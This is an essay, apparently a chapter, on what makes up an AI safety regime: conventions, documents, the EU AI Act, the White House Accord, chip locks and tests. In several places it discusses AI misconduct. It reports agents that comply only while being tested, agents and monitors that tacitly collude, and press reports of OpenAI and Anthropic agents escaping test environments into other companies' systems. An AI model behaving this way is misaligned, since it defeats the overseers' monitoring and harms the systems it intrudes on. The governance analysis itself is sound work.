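In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether language models can develop conventions without anyone choosing one for them. In the basic version, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told it was part of a larger group. The groups still settled on a single letter.

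Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even where individual copies showed no initial preference for them. Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always gave a different letter from the one the group had settled on. A large enough minority of these copies could make the whole group switch, but the size required varied greatly with the model and the established letter. The experiments used three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the leading models of 2026.

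Agreement among 24 copies of one model is less surprising than agreement among 24 people. The copies respond similarly to similar records, and the instructions rewarded them for matching. They also didn't have a convention in Lewis's sense, because they couldn't know there was a wider group to expect conformity from. At most, each had something like an empirical expectation about its next partner. The copies had no opportunity to object to a partner's choice, so the experiment didn't test whether they could develop normative expectations.

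They wouldn't have an institution on Stotts's theory either, because they were all doing the same thing and so had no distinct roles. A better candidate would be a system in which one model writes software, another monitors it and a third decides how to respond to alarms. Stotts allows that non-conscious machines could form institutions if they can meet her conditions, which include copying each other.

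Stotts would probably class a model under evaluation as a tool, like a courthouse. A model that watches another and raises alarms does a job that a person could do, so under her theory it might be part of the regime whether or not it believes anything. She allows that political philosophers and social scientists may still want to study only institutions with intentions behind them. For someone running a testing programme, the monitoring model is at least partly a member of the regime, because the regime depends on what the model does, even if it has no expectations in the ordinary sense.

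### Rules for agents that don't accept them

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing AI agents from outside because they don't think developers can rely on training to make agents share the aims behind a rule. In one experiment they cite, agents trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still made their way skilfully to the end. During training they had seemed to be trying to get the coin, much as Lab B's decision to hold back an expensive model looked like Lab A's caution.

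Training agents one at a time may also fail to prevent problems that arise between them. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulated markets in which agents, without being told to collude, divided up the trade or competed less. Each agent was doing what its owner wanted, and an audit of any single agent might have found nothing wrong.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of a system of agents. It specifies which agents may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Monitors watch the agents at work, and rewards and penalties are supposed to make compliance each agent's best choice. Pierucci and colleagues intend this approach to complement training. Their paper sets out the theory, and a companion paper applies it to pricing agents in a simulated market.

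The scheme needs agents to predict the penalties, but not to accept the rules. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 40 if a monitor catches it. Complying is better for the agent if it puts the chance of detection above 25%. As Pierucci and colleagues note, some models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Such an agent might put the chance at 50% during the test and 5% afterwards, and so comply only until the test ended. In Hart's terms, the agents would be like citizens who obey the law out of fear.

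Somebody therefore has to be the official. Pierucci and colleagues would distribute the work of making agents follow the rules across a network of people and AI agents. If a monitoring agent also responds only to penalties, another monitor has to watch it, and so on, which is Basu's question about the traffic warden. The chain could end with a person who accepts the rules and would enforce them without pressure. It could also form a circle in which every monitor expects the others to punish it for neglecting its job.

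A circle of AI monitors would be risky because the monitors might come to expect each other to overlook breaches, just as the agents that Pierucci and colleagues want to govern can tacitly agree to divide up a market. Ashery and colleagues' results suggest that a minority could move the whole group to such an arrangement. The people in charge would still believe that the monitors were doing their job, like the spectators in Stotts's sports league. To prevent this, people with enough independence and technical knowledge to disagree with the monitors would have to keep checking their decisions.

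Extending such a system to a developer's staff would raise a different problem. If a company relied on penalties to make its engineers run every test, they might run the tests but stop telling anyone when a test was badly designed. Zucker's 1987 review describes one school of thought in which sanctions weaken an institution, because needing them implies that people find the alternatives attractive. Another school treats state coercion as a normal way for institutions to develop, so whether sanctions weaken institutions is far from settled.

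## What documents contribute

Some things, such as debts and companies, seem to exist mainly as written records. If parts of an AI safety regime are like them, its documents may be as much a part of the institution as its members' expectations. Basu's phrase "ink on paper", by contrast, suggests that a legal text matters only through the beliefs it produces.

### Signing and registering

A speech act is an utterance that does something, such as a promise or an apology. In *Document Acts* (2014), the philosopher Barry Smith argues that people can also do things with documents. A contract creates an obligation, a licence gives permission, and a notice of dismissal ends a job. Unlike speech, a document lasts, so people can inspect it, amend it, countersign it and file it with other documents. A will can create rights and obligations that last after its author's death.

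Suppose a chief executive promises the head of a testing office over dinner that the office will get every new model. If both of them change jobs, their successors may never hear about the promise. A signed agreement between the company and the office would give the successors a written commitment they could hold each other to.

Smith draws on the historian Michael Clanchy, who studied how people in England came to trust writing. "To record" something had meant to bear oral witness to it, but in the thirteenth century it came to mean to produce a document. By 1300, hundreds of thousands of charters gave peasant smallholders title to their land. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto found something similar in present-day Tanzania, where villagers far from any official registry had written thousands of their own documents to establish property, obtain credit and set up businesses. These documents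 were useful even without a state to enforce them, and their force seems to have come from the neighbours who accepted them.

### A debt that nobody remembers

Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million for 30 years and later sells the loan to an investment fund. Twenty years into the loan, everyone who arranged it has retired. The fund's employees know it owns several thousand loans, but none of them could name this one. The company has spent the money but still owes it.

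No one remembers this debt, so its records seem to be the only physical thing that keeps it in existence. Smith thinks that memories can sustain debts in small societies, but that large ones need documents. He calls debts and corporations quasi-abstract, meaning that they have no physical parts but begin at a particular time and depend on people and documents. A corporation can replace all its staff and buildings, and a shell company may never have had any.

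Searle would say that a corporation is only a pattern in what people do. Smith replies that we can't describe what they do without mentioning the corporation, since a clerk who records a payment has to record who it came from. His main example is mortgage securitisation, in which banks bundle home loans together and sell investors a share of the income. It involves layers of trusts, companies and loan packages, linked by ownership and debt. Smith's argument is a good reason to keep talking about debts and corporations, but it doesn't show that they consist of documents, and he doesn't claim that they do.

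The debt needs a record, even if only in people's memories, and people who treat such records as binding. If every copy of the contract burned but people on both sides remembered the loan, the company would still owe the money, though the fund might struggle to prove it. But if courts, banks and companies all stopped treating loan contracts as binding, a surviving contract would only be evidence of an old payment.

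The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris goes further in *Documentality*, where he proposes the law "Object = Inscribed Act", meaning that a social object is a recorded act between at least two people. In *Constitutive Rules* (2018), he argues that recordings and documents are enough to explain the social world, without the shared intentions on which Searle relies. On this view, an AI safety regime would consist entirely of its records.

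However, *Documentalità* allows the record to be on any material "from marble to neurons". Ferraris needs this to account for a promise made over dinner, which exists only in two people's heads. But an engineer's expectation that a rival will test its models is also in someone's head. Once memories count as records, the thesis no longer favours documents over expectations, and a government can't use it to decide whether to spend money on statutes or on experienced staff.

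Davies (2014), in *What Documents Cannot Do*, argues the opposite, that documents don't create social objects and at most corroborate some social facts. This is plausible for the promise, because a signed note would only be evidence of what the two people had already agreed. It is less plausible for a corporation, because even if its founders have agreed on everything beforehand, under modern company law they have no corporation until they register one.

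### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some of the most stable rules in politics are unwritten conventions. A British bill needs the monarch's assent to become law. No written rule obliges the monarch to give it, but no monarch has refused since 1708. No American president won a third term until Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940, although the Constitution did not forbid it.

Roosevelt's victory also shows that a popular president could break the two-term convention, which had lasted for nearly a century and a half, simply by standing again and winning. Congress and the states then added a two-term limit to the Constitution through an amendment that took effect in 1951. Anyone who ignores the limit now has to get past election officials and courts as well as voters.

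In the blog post *Institutions don't exist*, Bancroft writes that "universities are not their buildings, and polities are not their texts." He was prompted partly by British reports that universities had "closed" when only their buildings had. He argues that every country has an unwritten constitution, because a written one means nothing unless people in government will follow a much larger set of unwritten norms. He is right that a text can't make officials follow it, but he goes too far in saying that a written constitution means nothing without those norms, given what the amendment of 1951 added.

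A document creates an obligation only if the person who signs it has the authority to do so, as Smith accepts. That authority often comes from another document. A regulator gets its powers from a law, and the legislature gets its powers from a constitution or treaty. In Hart's account of law, the chain ends with officials who accept a rule about what counts as law. Another document would not make them accept it, so every written power depends on something unwritten. A modern regulator still needs documents, because without them nobody would know whether the maximum fine was 3% or 4% of turnover.

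### Four jobs

Documents serve at least four purposes in a regime, and some of these are much easier than others to achieve without a particular text.

| Job | Could another text do it? | Could people do it without a text? |
|---|---|---|
| Record a rule | Yes, if it preserves the content | Only if the rule is simple and the group is small |
| Make a rule common knowledge | Yes, if it is equally public | Yes, for example at a ceremony |
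| Fix one option among several | Yes, though switching is costly once people have settled | Yes, through custom |
| Confer legal power | Only if lawmakers adopt it by the recognised procedure | Occasionally, through long custom |

A copy of a safety policy records its rules as well as the original does, but a paraphrase may not, because a small change of wording could move a threshold. Five people could remember a promise to test every new model, but probably not the details of how to decide which models are dangerous.

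Publicity matters more than wording for common knowledge, so a clumsy speech that all the developers watch together might be enough.

Documents are especially useful for solving coordination problems. If five developers wanted a common format for reporting test results and any of ten formats would work, publishing one of them could be enough to get all five to use it. Replacing that format a year later would be harder, because a developer that switched alone would produce results nobody could compare with the others'. Publishing a second format could make matters worse by leaving the industry with two standards.

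Legal power depends most on having a properly adopted text. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published a list of fines for AI companies on its website, even with the same wording as in an EU law, no company would have owed anything until the EU's lawmakers adopted the list. Some legal powers come from custom, such as the British government's power to make treaties, but custom can take centuries to develop, so a new regulator can't rely on it.

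### When written rights change what governments do

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights promised in national constitutions with those governments respect. They called a constitution a sham if it promised many rights but the government respected few of them. They also recognised the reverse case, in which a government respects far more rights than its constitution promises. Australia, for example, has no national bill of rights, yet Australians can criticise their government more freely than people in many countries whose constitutions guarantee free speech.

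Such comparisons don't show whether writing a right down makes any difference. Adam Chilton and Versteeg examined this for six political rights in 186 countries in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, chiefly the rights to form trade unions and political parties, from those that people exercise as individuals. Governments respected the organisational rights better where the constitution included them, but Chilton and Versteeg found no such association for the individual rights. In a 2015 study, they had found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture reduced it.

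They attribute the difference to who can defend the right. A union has members, money and a strong interest in its own survival, so it can protest or go to court when the government ignores the text. A prisoner facing torture usually has none of these advantages. Countries that put union rights in their constitutions may already have been more willing to respect them, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. Evidence about governments and unions also may not apply to regulators and AI companies. Still, the explanation is a reason to ask whether an AI safety document creates or strengthens an organisation that would lose something if people ignored it.

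### The power to fine

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives the European Commission power over companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models to evaluate them and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies under Article 101, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, as the trade publication etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026).

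The Commission began with requests for information, which its AI Office sent in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about the security of their models, their use of independent evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance talks.

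The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information, though a company might take the title to mean that answering is optional. Each request must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq explains that answering is optional for some requests about AI systems, but a misleading answer can still lead to a fine.

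Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that the companies that received the safety questions had replied. In November she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had just sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and a legal duty to report can't make a company disclose information it doesn't have.

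In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after the power to fine took effect, no fine under Article 101 had become public.

The article still has practical force, unlike the French ban on trousers. Without the Act, the Commission could have sent the same questions, but the companies would have had no legal duty to answer them. They also know that the Commission fines technology companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, according to etailment.

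Companies also have reasons to expect weaker enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report which found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could start a dispute with Washington.

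It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. OpenAI interpreted its own framework when the wording was ambiguous, but the Commission will have to take a position on the Act, and a company that disagrees can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The regime would then have something like the common court that Hadfield's account calls for, at least for companies that do business in Europe.

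The Act also gives some outsiders a reason to defend it, much as unions defend the right to unionize. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. The AI Office has a separate tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. A company that depends on a model has a commercial interest in accurate documentation of that model, but it may hesitate to accuse its own supplier.

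### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

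Each signatory is supposed to set up four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

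The Accord did not establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become part of a law.

Six executives signed the same page in public, which made their promises common knowledge. The Accord settles much less about what the companies will do, because two of them could hire auditors with completely different methods and both comply. It also gives officials no new powers, so a regulator could not cite it to request information from a signatory the way the Commission cites Article 91.

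Officials and signatories have taken some steps since September. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that standards for the audits still have to be developed.

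These dates make it much easier to catch a company breaking its word, since an outsider can ask on 1 January whether it has an auditor. They come from a White House statement about the meeting, and that statement makes the Accord more precise without replacing it. The statement is evidence that the companies take the Accord seriously enough to meet about it, but it only describes what they intend to do, so it is not yet evidence that anyone has audited a model because of the Accord.

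Floridi lists four signs that a voluntary text is likely to lead to binding rules: an expiry date or review mechanism, an explicit plan to prepare a binding text on a set timetable, specific responsibilities for identifiable parties, and some duty to monitor or report. A text with none of these will almost certainly replace binding rules. Even a text with all four may come to nothing if political support collapses.

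The Accord assigns responsibilities reasonably well, because it specifies which bodies six named companies are to set up. It also requires some reporting, though only to a company's own board committee. It mentions possible future laws but gives no timetable for them, and press accounts describe no expiry date or review of the Accord itself. This puts it somewhere between Floridi's two kinds of text, and ahead of most of the international declarations he criticises.

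The bodies that the Accord calls for could come to defend it, as unions defend their rights. An internal team whose budget depends on the Accord would have a reason to object if the company lost interest in it. But the company could dissolve the team, and it hires the auditor that is supposed to find its faults. The auditor would report any serious fault to the board committee, and press accounts mention no duty for the auditor or the committee to tell the government or the public.

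## What models, tests and computing hardware contribute

A developer can ignore the White House Accord and can challenge an AI Act fine in court, but it could not ignore or challenge a chip that wouldn't run an untested model. Such chips would enforce the testing rule even if nobody believed in it any more, so equipment might be a larger part of the regime than the expectations view implies.

### The weight on the hotel key

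The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991) that social theorists have trouble explaining order and power partly because they overlook artefacts, which make social forces last. In his example, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the desk when they go out. He asks them to and puts up a sign, but many still walk off with the keys. He then attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand in their keys to be rid of the weight, whether or not they read the sign or care about the hotel.

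The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar point about software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He distinguished four things that constrain people: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical or digital world is built. Laws and norms work mainly through what people know and expect, but a locked door stops a thief who didn't know it was locked. Lessig thought software was the architecture of the internet. He also stressed that people write it and could write it differently, so they should answer for what it prevents.

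Some scholars define a regime to include equipment. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, treats AI as a configuration of technologies, infrastructure, markets, rules and expectations. This sense of "regime" comes from research on technological change, and Herrera applies it to the whole AI economy. It doesn't settle what the AI safety regime consists of, but his test for infrastructure is useful. Equipment has become infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption.

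Equipment constrains behavior only as long as people leave it in place. American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many drivers hated it, and some disconnected it. Before the end of 1974, Congress stopped regulators from requiring it.

The Clipper chip did even worse. The Clinton administration wanted phone makers to use this encryption chip, which had a built-in way for the government to listen in. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, only one commercial phone included it, and political support disappeared after a researcher found a major flaw. The Center opposes new rules for AI chips, so it has a reason to choose this example, but the example is fair because a chip can't restrain anyone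 if hardly anyone installs it.

### Governing through chips

Chips are an attractive place to enforce rules about AI. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Officials can also count chips more easily than copies of a model, which anyone with the file can make.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

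Location verification is the most developed response. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the message takes 10 milliseconds to get there and back, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make the reply arrive early.

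The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on advanced chips that leave the United States. Under Huizenga's (2026) version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a company could comply by using such a signal, regular inspections, or statements from a reliable firm that all the chips are accounted for. The bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or anything for chips inside the United States, where American developers have many of their data centres. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the mechanisms and could waive them under certain conditions, such as when they would unduly burden American competitiveness.

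Congress was close to passing the bill in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has started to use location checks. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software was already monitoring more than 100,000 chips.

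Nvidia had introduced this software in 2025, so having the technology was evidently not enough. In March 2026 an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia made the software compulsory for these customers only when the bill was about to advance and the company's chief executive was about to face hostile senators. The timing suggests that Nvidia's expectations of Congress influenced the decision more than the software's capabilities did.

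All these measures work like alarms. They can tell an official that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip keeps running. Several proposals would turn the alarm into a lock:

- *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to work at all.
- Foster plans a bill under which a chip would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.
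- In March 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a rule on small exports, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. A buyer could avoid needing a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and disabled the links between them, which would make large training runs very difficult.

A chip could also count its own calculations and stop at a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis finding that Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that could be adapted for this. A more ambitious design puts a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. But the same paper cites an assessment that rated on-chip mechanisms technologically immature and found no working prototypes.

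### The testing game with a lock

No measure in force or before Congress checks whether anyone has tested a model. But suppose future chips had a lock that let them run a new model only if it had a licence, and only tested models were supposed to get one. As in the original testing game, developers get 3 each if both test, a developer that tests alone gets 0, and one that skips testing gets 2. The lock blocks an untested model with probability q. If it does, the developer's payoff falls by 3, from 2 to −1.

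Skipping is worth 2 − 3q on average. Testing is still worth 3p, where p is the chance that the other developer tests. Testing is therefore better when 3p is greater than 2 − 3q, that is, when p is greater than 2/3 − q.

| Chance that the lock blocks an untested model (q) | Average value of skipping | Confidence in the other developer needed (p) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00 | above 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | above 0.42 |
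| 0.5 | 0.50 | above 0.17 |
| Above 0.67 | below 0 | none |

A developer that puts p at 0.5 would skip testing without the lock. With a lock that works half the time, testing is worth 1.5 and skipping 0.5, so the developer tests. If the lock works more than two-thirds of the time, even a developer certain that its rival will skip does better by testing. The developers then no longer need shared expectations about each other, which seems to prove the materialist right.

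The table may even understate the lock's effect. In the table, a developer who tests alone always loses its customers to the untested rival, but it would keep them if the lock blocked the rival's model. Suppose the lone tester then gets 3. Testing is worth 3p + 3q(1 − p), which makes it the better choice at any p once q is above 1/3, so even a lock that missed three out of five untested models could be enough.

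So far, the lock has the same effect as a fine of 3 that a regulator imposes with probability q. But a fine requires an official to act each time, and the untested model may still be on sale afterwards. The lock also works on a developer who doesn't know about it. That developer acts as if q were 0 and skips the test, but at q = 0.5 the lock still stops its model half the time. Lessig's example of a thief at a locked door works the same way. Basu's theory of law has no equivalent, since a law can't stop a driver who doesn't know it exists.

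The result depends on how well the lock distinguishes tested models from untested ones. If it also blocks tested models by mistake with probability e, with the same loss of 3, testing is better only when p is greater than 2/3 − (q − e). If a lock blocks half of all models, tested or not, q and e are both 0.5, and developers need as much confidence in each other as they did without it. A location check has this problem because it can keep a chip out of China but can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one in the same building.

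### Who holds the keys

A chip can verify a signature but not the quality of the tests behind it. People have to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be, what counts as having tested it, and whether to sign.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes how the signing could work. A governing body reviews the case for running a system and signs a licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the licence and counts its own use against the budget without contacting anyone, and a hardware limit caps what any licence can allow. The governing body can therefore deliberate slowly, because the chip keeps enforcing the body's last decision in the meantime. The paper concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governance authority, and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or several stakeholders together could hold the key.

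Suppose five people hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. A developer under pressure asks them to license a model that it hasn't properly tested. Each keyholder would rather refuse, but will do so only if her refusal is more likely than not to stop the model, because anyone who refuses in vain will be blamed for obstruction. Her refusal stops the model if at least two of the other four also refuse. If she thinks each of them has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least two will is 69%, and she refuses. If she thinks each has a 30% chance, it is 35%, and she signs. The others make the same calculation. The same chips, keys and code therefore keep the model from running in the first case but not in the second, because the keyholders expect different things of one another.

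This is the testing game with the keyholders as players, so expectations still matter, but the lock greatly reduces the number of people who must hold them. The regime now depends mainly on five keyholders, the officials who appoint them and the company that designs the chip, rather than on every developer's leaders and many of their staff. Five people would be easier for a government to train and protect than five thousand, but they would also be easier for an attacker or a president to pressure.

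When testing is voluntary, developers can release untested models if the testers lose their funding and stop work. Expiring chip licences change this, because the chips stop running if the keyholders aren't there to renew them, so a developer that wants to avoid testing no longer benefits from neglect. However, a shutdown would give everyone who relied on those chips, including hospitals whose requests would be hard to refuse, an urgent reason to demand a way round the lock.

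The keyholders could also sign everything put in front of them. The chips would then work perfectly and the developers would all have valid licences, but the regime would have the same weakness as the sports league's watchdog, despite its better equipment.

### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, shows what can happen when people dislike what their code has done. The fund existed as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger of who owns what, including a currency called ether. Investors put in ether worth about $150 million and were to vote on how to spend it. Under the fund's published terms, its code took precedence over any explanation of the code.

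In June 2016 someone noticed that the program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the account's balance. They requested another withdrawal during each payment and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The program moved the money into a separate fund, from which nobody could withdraw it for several weeks. Every computer on the network had run the code correctly. If the code was the rule, nobody had broken it, as someone who claimed to be the attacker argued in an open letter.

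Ethereum's developers spent those weeks debating what to do. In July they released new software with a special exception that moved the money to an account from which investors could recover it. Most users adopted the altered ledger. A minority thought a ledger was worthless if people could change it whenever they disliked a result, so they kept the old one going as Ethereum Classic.

The code did constrain people. Nobody could order the money back, as a bank's managers could have done, and the delay that saved the investors was part of the program. The developers also had to persuade many strangers to install new software.

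Most people went on calling the altered ledger Ethereum because they expected others to accept payments on it. The minority kept the unaltered ledger and the old rules, so if Ethereum had been its artefacts, they would have had the original and everyone else would have left. The two groups also disagreed about whether a theft or a valid transaction had taken place, and nothing in the code could settle it.

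Chips are harder to replace than Ethereum's ledger, so they constrain their users more than Ethereum's code did. Anyone could copy the ledger for almost nothing, so each side could have its own. Developers who disliked a lock on an advanced chip couldn't copy the chip without the lock, and might wait years for another manufacturer to make an unlocked one. However, if the manufacturer can update the chip's software remotely, it might be able to remove the lock in an afternoon without persuading the users. The strength of a lock therefore depends on how many people have to agree to remove it and how long that takes them.

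### Tests that wear out

A lock for untested models also depends on tests that can still measure what models can do, and AI tests quickly become too easy for that. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would take. By May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It could say that a model had reached at least 16 hours, but it could not reliably compare two models that were both above that level.

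SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, stopped being useful in a different way. OpenAI published it in 2024, after people had checked the problems by hand, and developers routinely reported their scores on it. By Herrera's standard it had come close to being infrastructure, since the industry had organised its comparisons around it. But in February 2026, about 18 months after publishing it, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

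A numerical threshold in a law can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Suppose more efficient methods halve the calculation needed to reach a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the calculation, or 1.25 × 10²⁴. After four years, it would need only a sixty-fourth. Both new models would be as capable as the old one, but the presumption would not cover them.

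If developers keep spending more on training, models far less capable than the best available will also pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The threshold would then include models that worry hardly anyone and miss others with abilities that worried legislators when they set it. To keep regulating the same danger, the EU would have to change the threshold or rely on other criteria. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold and designate models below it.

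### When a new test is the successor of the old one

Until 2019 a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris defined the kilogram. Scientists then replaced it with a definition based on a constant of nature, but only after measuring that constant so precisely that nobody had to adjust their scales. The new definition counted as defining the same unit because it agreed with the cylinder at the moment of the change, even though the two had nothing physically in common.

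Testers can do something similar by running the old and new tests on the same models. Suppose a company's policy requires a closer look at any model that scores 60% on a cyber test, and the company wants to replace the test with a harder one. It runs several older models on both and finds that those with about 60% on the old test get about 35% on the new one. The company should then set the new threshold at 35%. Keeping the threshold at 60% would make the policy much more lenient, even though its wording stayed the same.

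A developer needs to make this comparison before every new model scores 100% on the old test. After that, it can only compare the two tests by running older models, so these are worth keeping even when nobody wants to use them. OpenAI made this kind of comparison possible by including GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests of Astra.

A new test has to be evidence about the same danger as the old one, and matching scores don't guarantee that. A quiz about computer security and a simulated break-in might rank ten older models in the same order, but a later model might answer every quiz question correctly and still be poor at breaking in. The fresh version of ExploitBench is a good successor because OpenAI replaced the security flaws but kept the task and the JavaScript engine.

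A test's difficulty may have to change for it to keep measuring the same level of danger. A kilogram of flour weighs the same whatever other people do, but the danger of a hacking ability depends on the defences it meets. If companies use AI to repair most of the flaws in their networks by 2028, a model that could break into a typical network of 2026 may be fairly harmless. A test that still used the 2026 network would be as difficult as before and would raise many false alarms. OpenAI's definition of Critical avoids part of this problem by referring to "hardened" targets, since people can keep updating what counts as hardened. However, they can also use that freedom to keep a profitable model below the threshold.

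A replacement test's result also has to serve the same purpose as the old one's. A company could replace a test with a technically equivalent one but publish the scores on its website without showing them to the committee that approves releases. The engineers would say they had updated the test, but nothing would have replaced the old test in the approval process.

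## The argument from replacement

Companies rewrite their safety policies, evaluators drop old tests and governments rename their testing offices, yet the testing of AI models goes on. This suggests that the regime must be something other than the things people keep replacing, and that it consists in what its members expect and understand. In full, the argument runs:

1. A regime can continue when people replace any of its artefacts.
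2. What can continue without a thing is not that thing.
3. So the regime is not its artefacts.
4. It cannot continue if its members lose their shared expectations and meanings.
5. So it consists in these expectations and meanings.

The argument is about half right. It shows that a regime is not identical to any particular policy, test or chip, but it doesn't show that a regime could exist without any such things, or that it consists only of expectations and meanings.

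### One at a time and all at once

Premise 1 could mean that a regime can survive the replacement of any one artefact while the others stay, or that it can survive the replacement of all of them at once. Nearly all the evidence is about replacing them one at a time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* notes that an organism can survive a change of any of its cells if the change doesn't disrupt it. Over the years it may replace nearly all of them. But if a surgeon removed every cell at once, no organism would be left to receive new ones.

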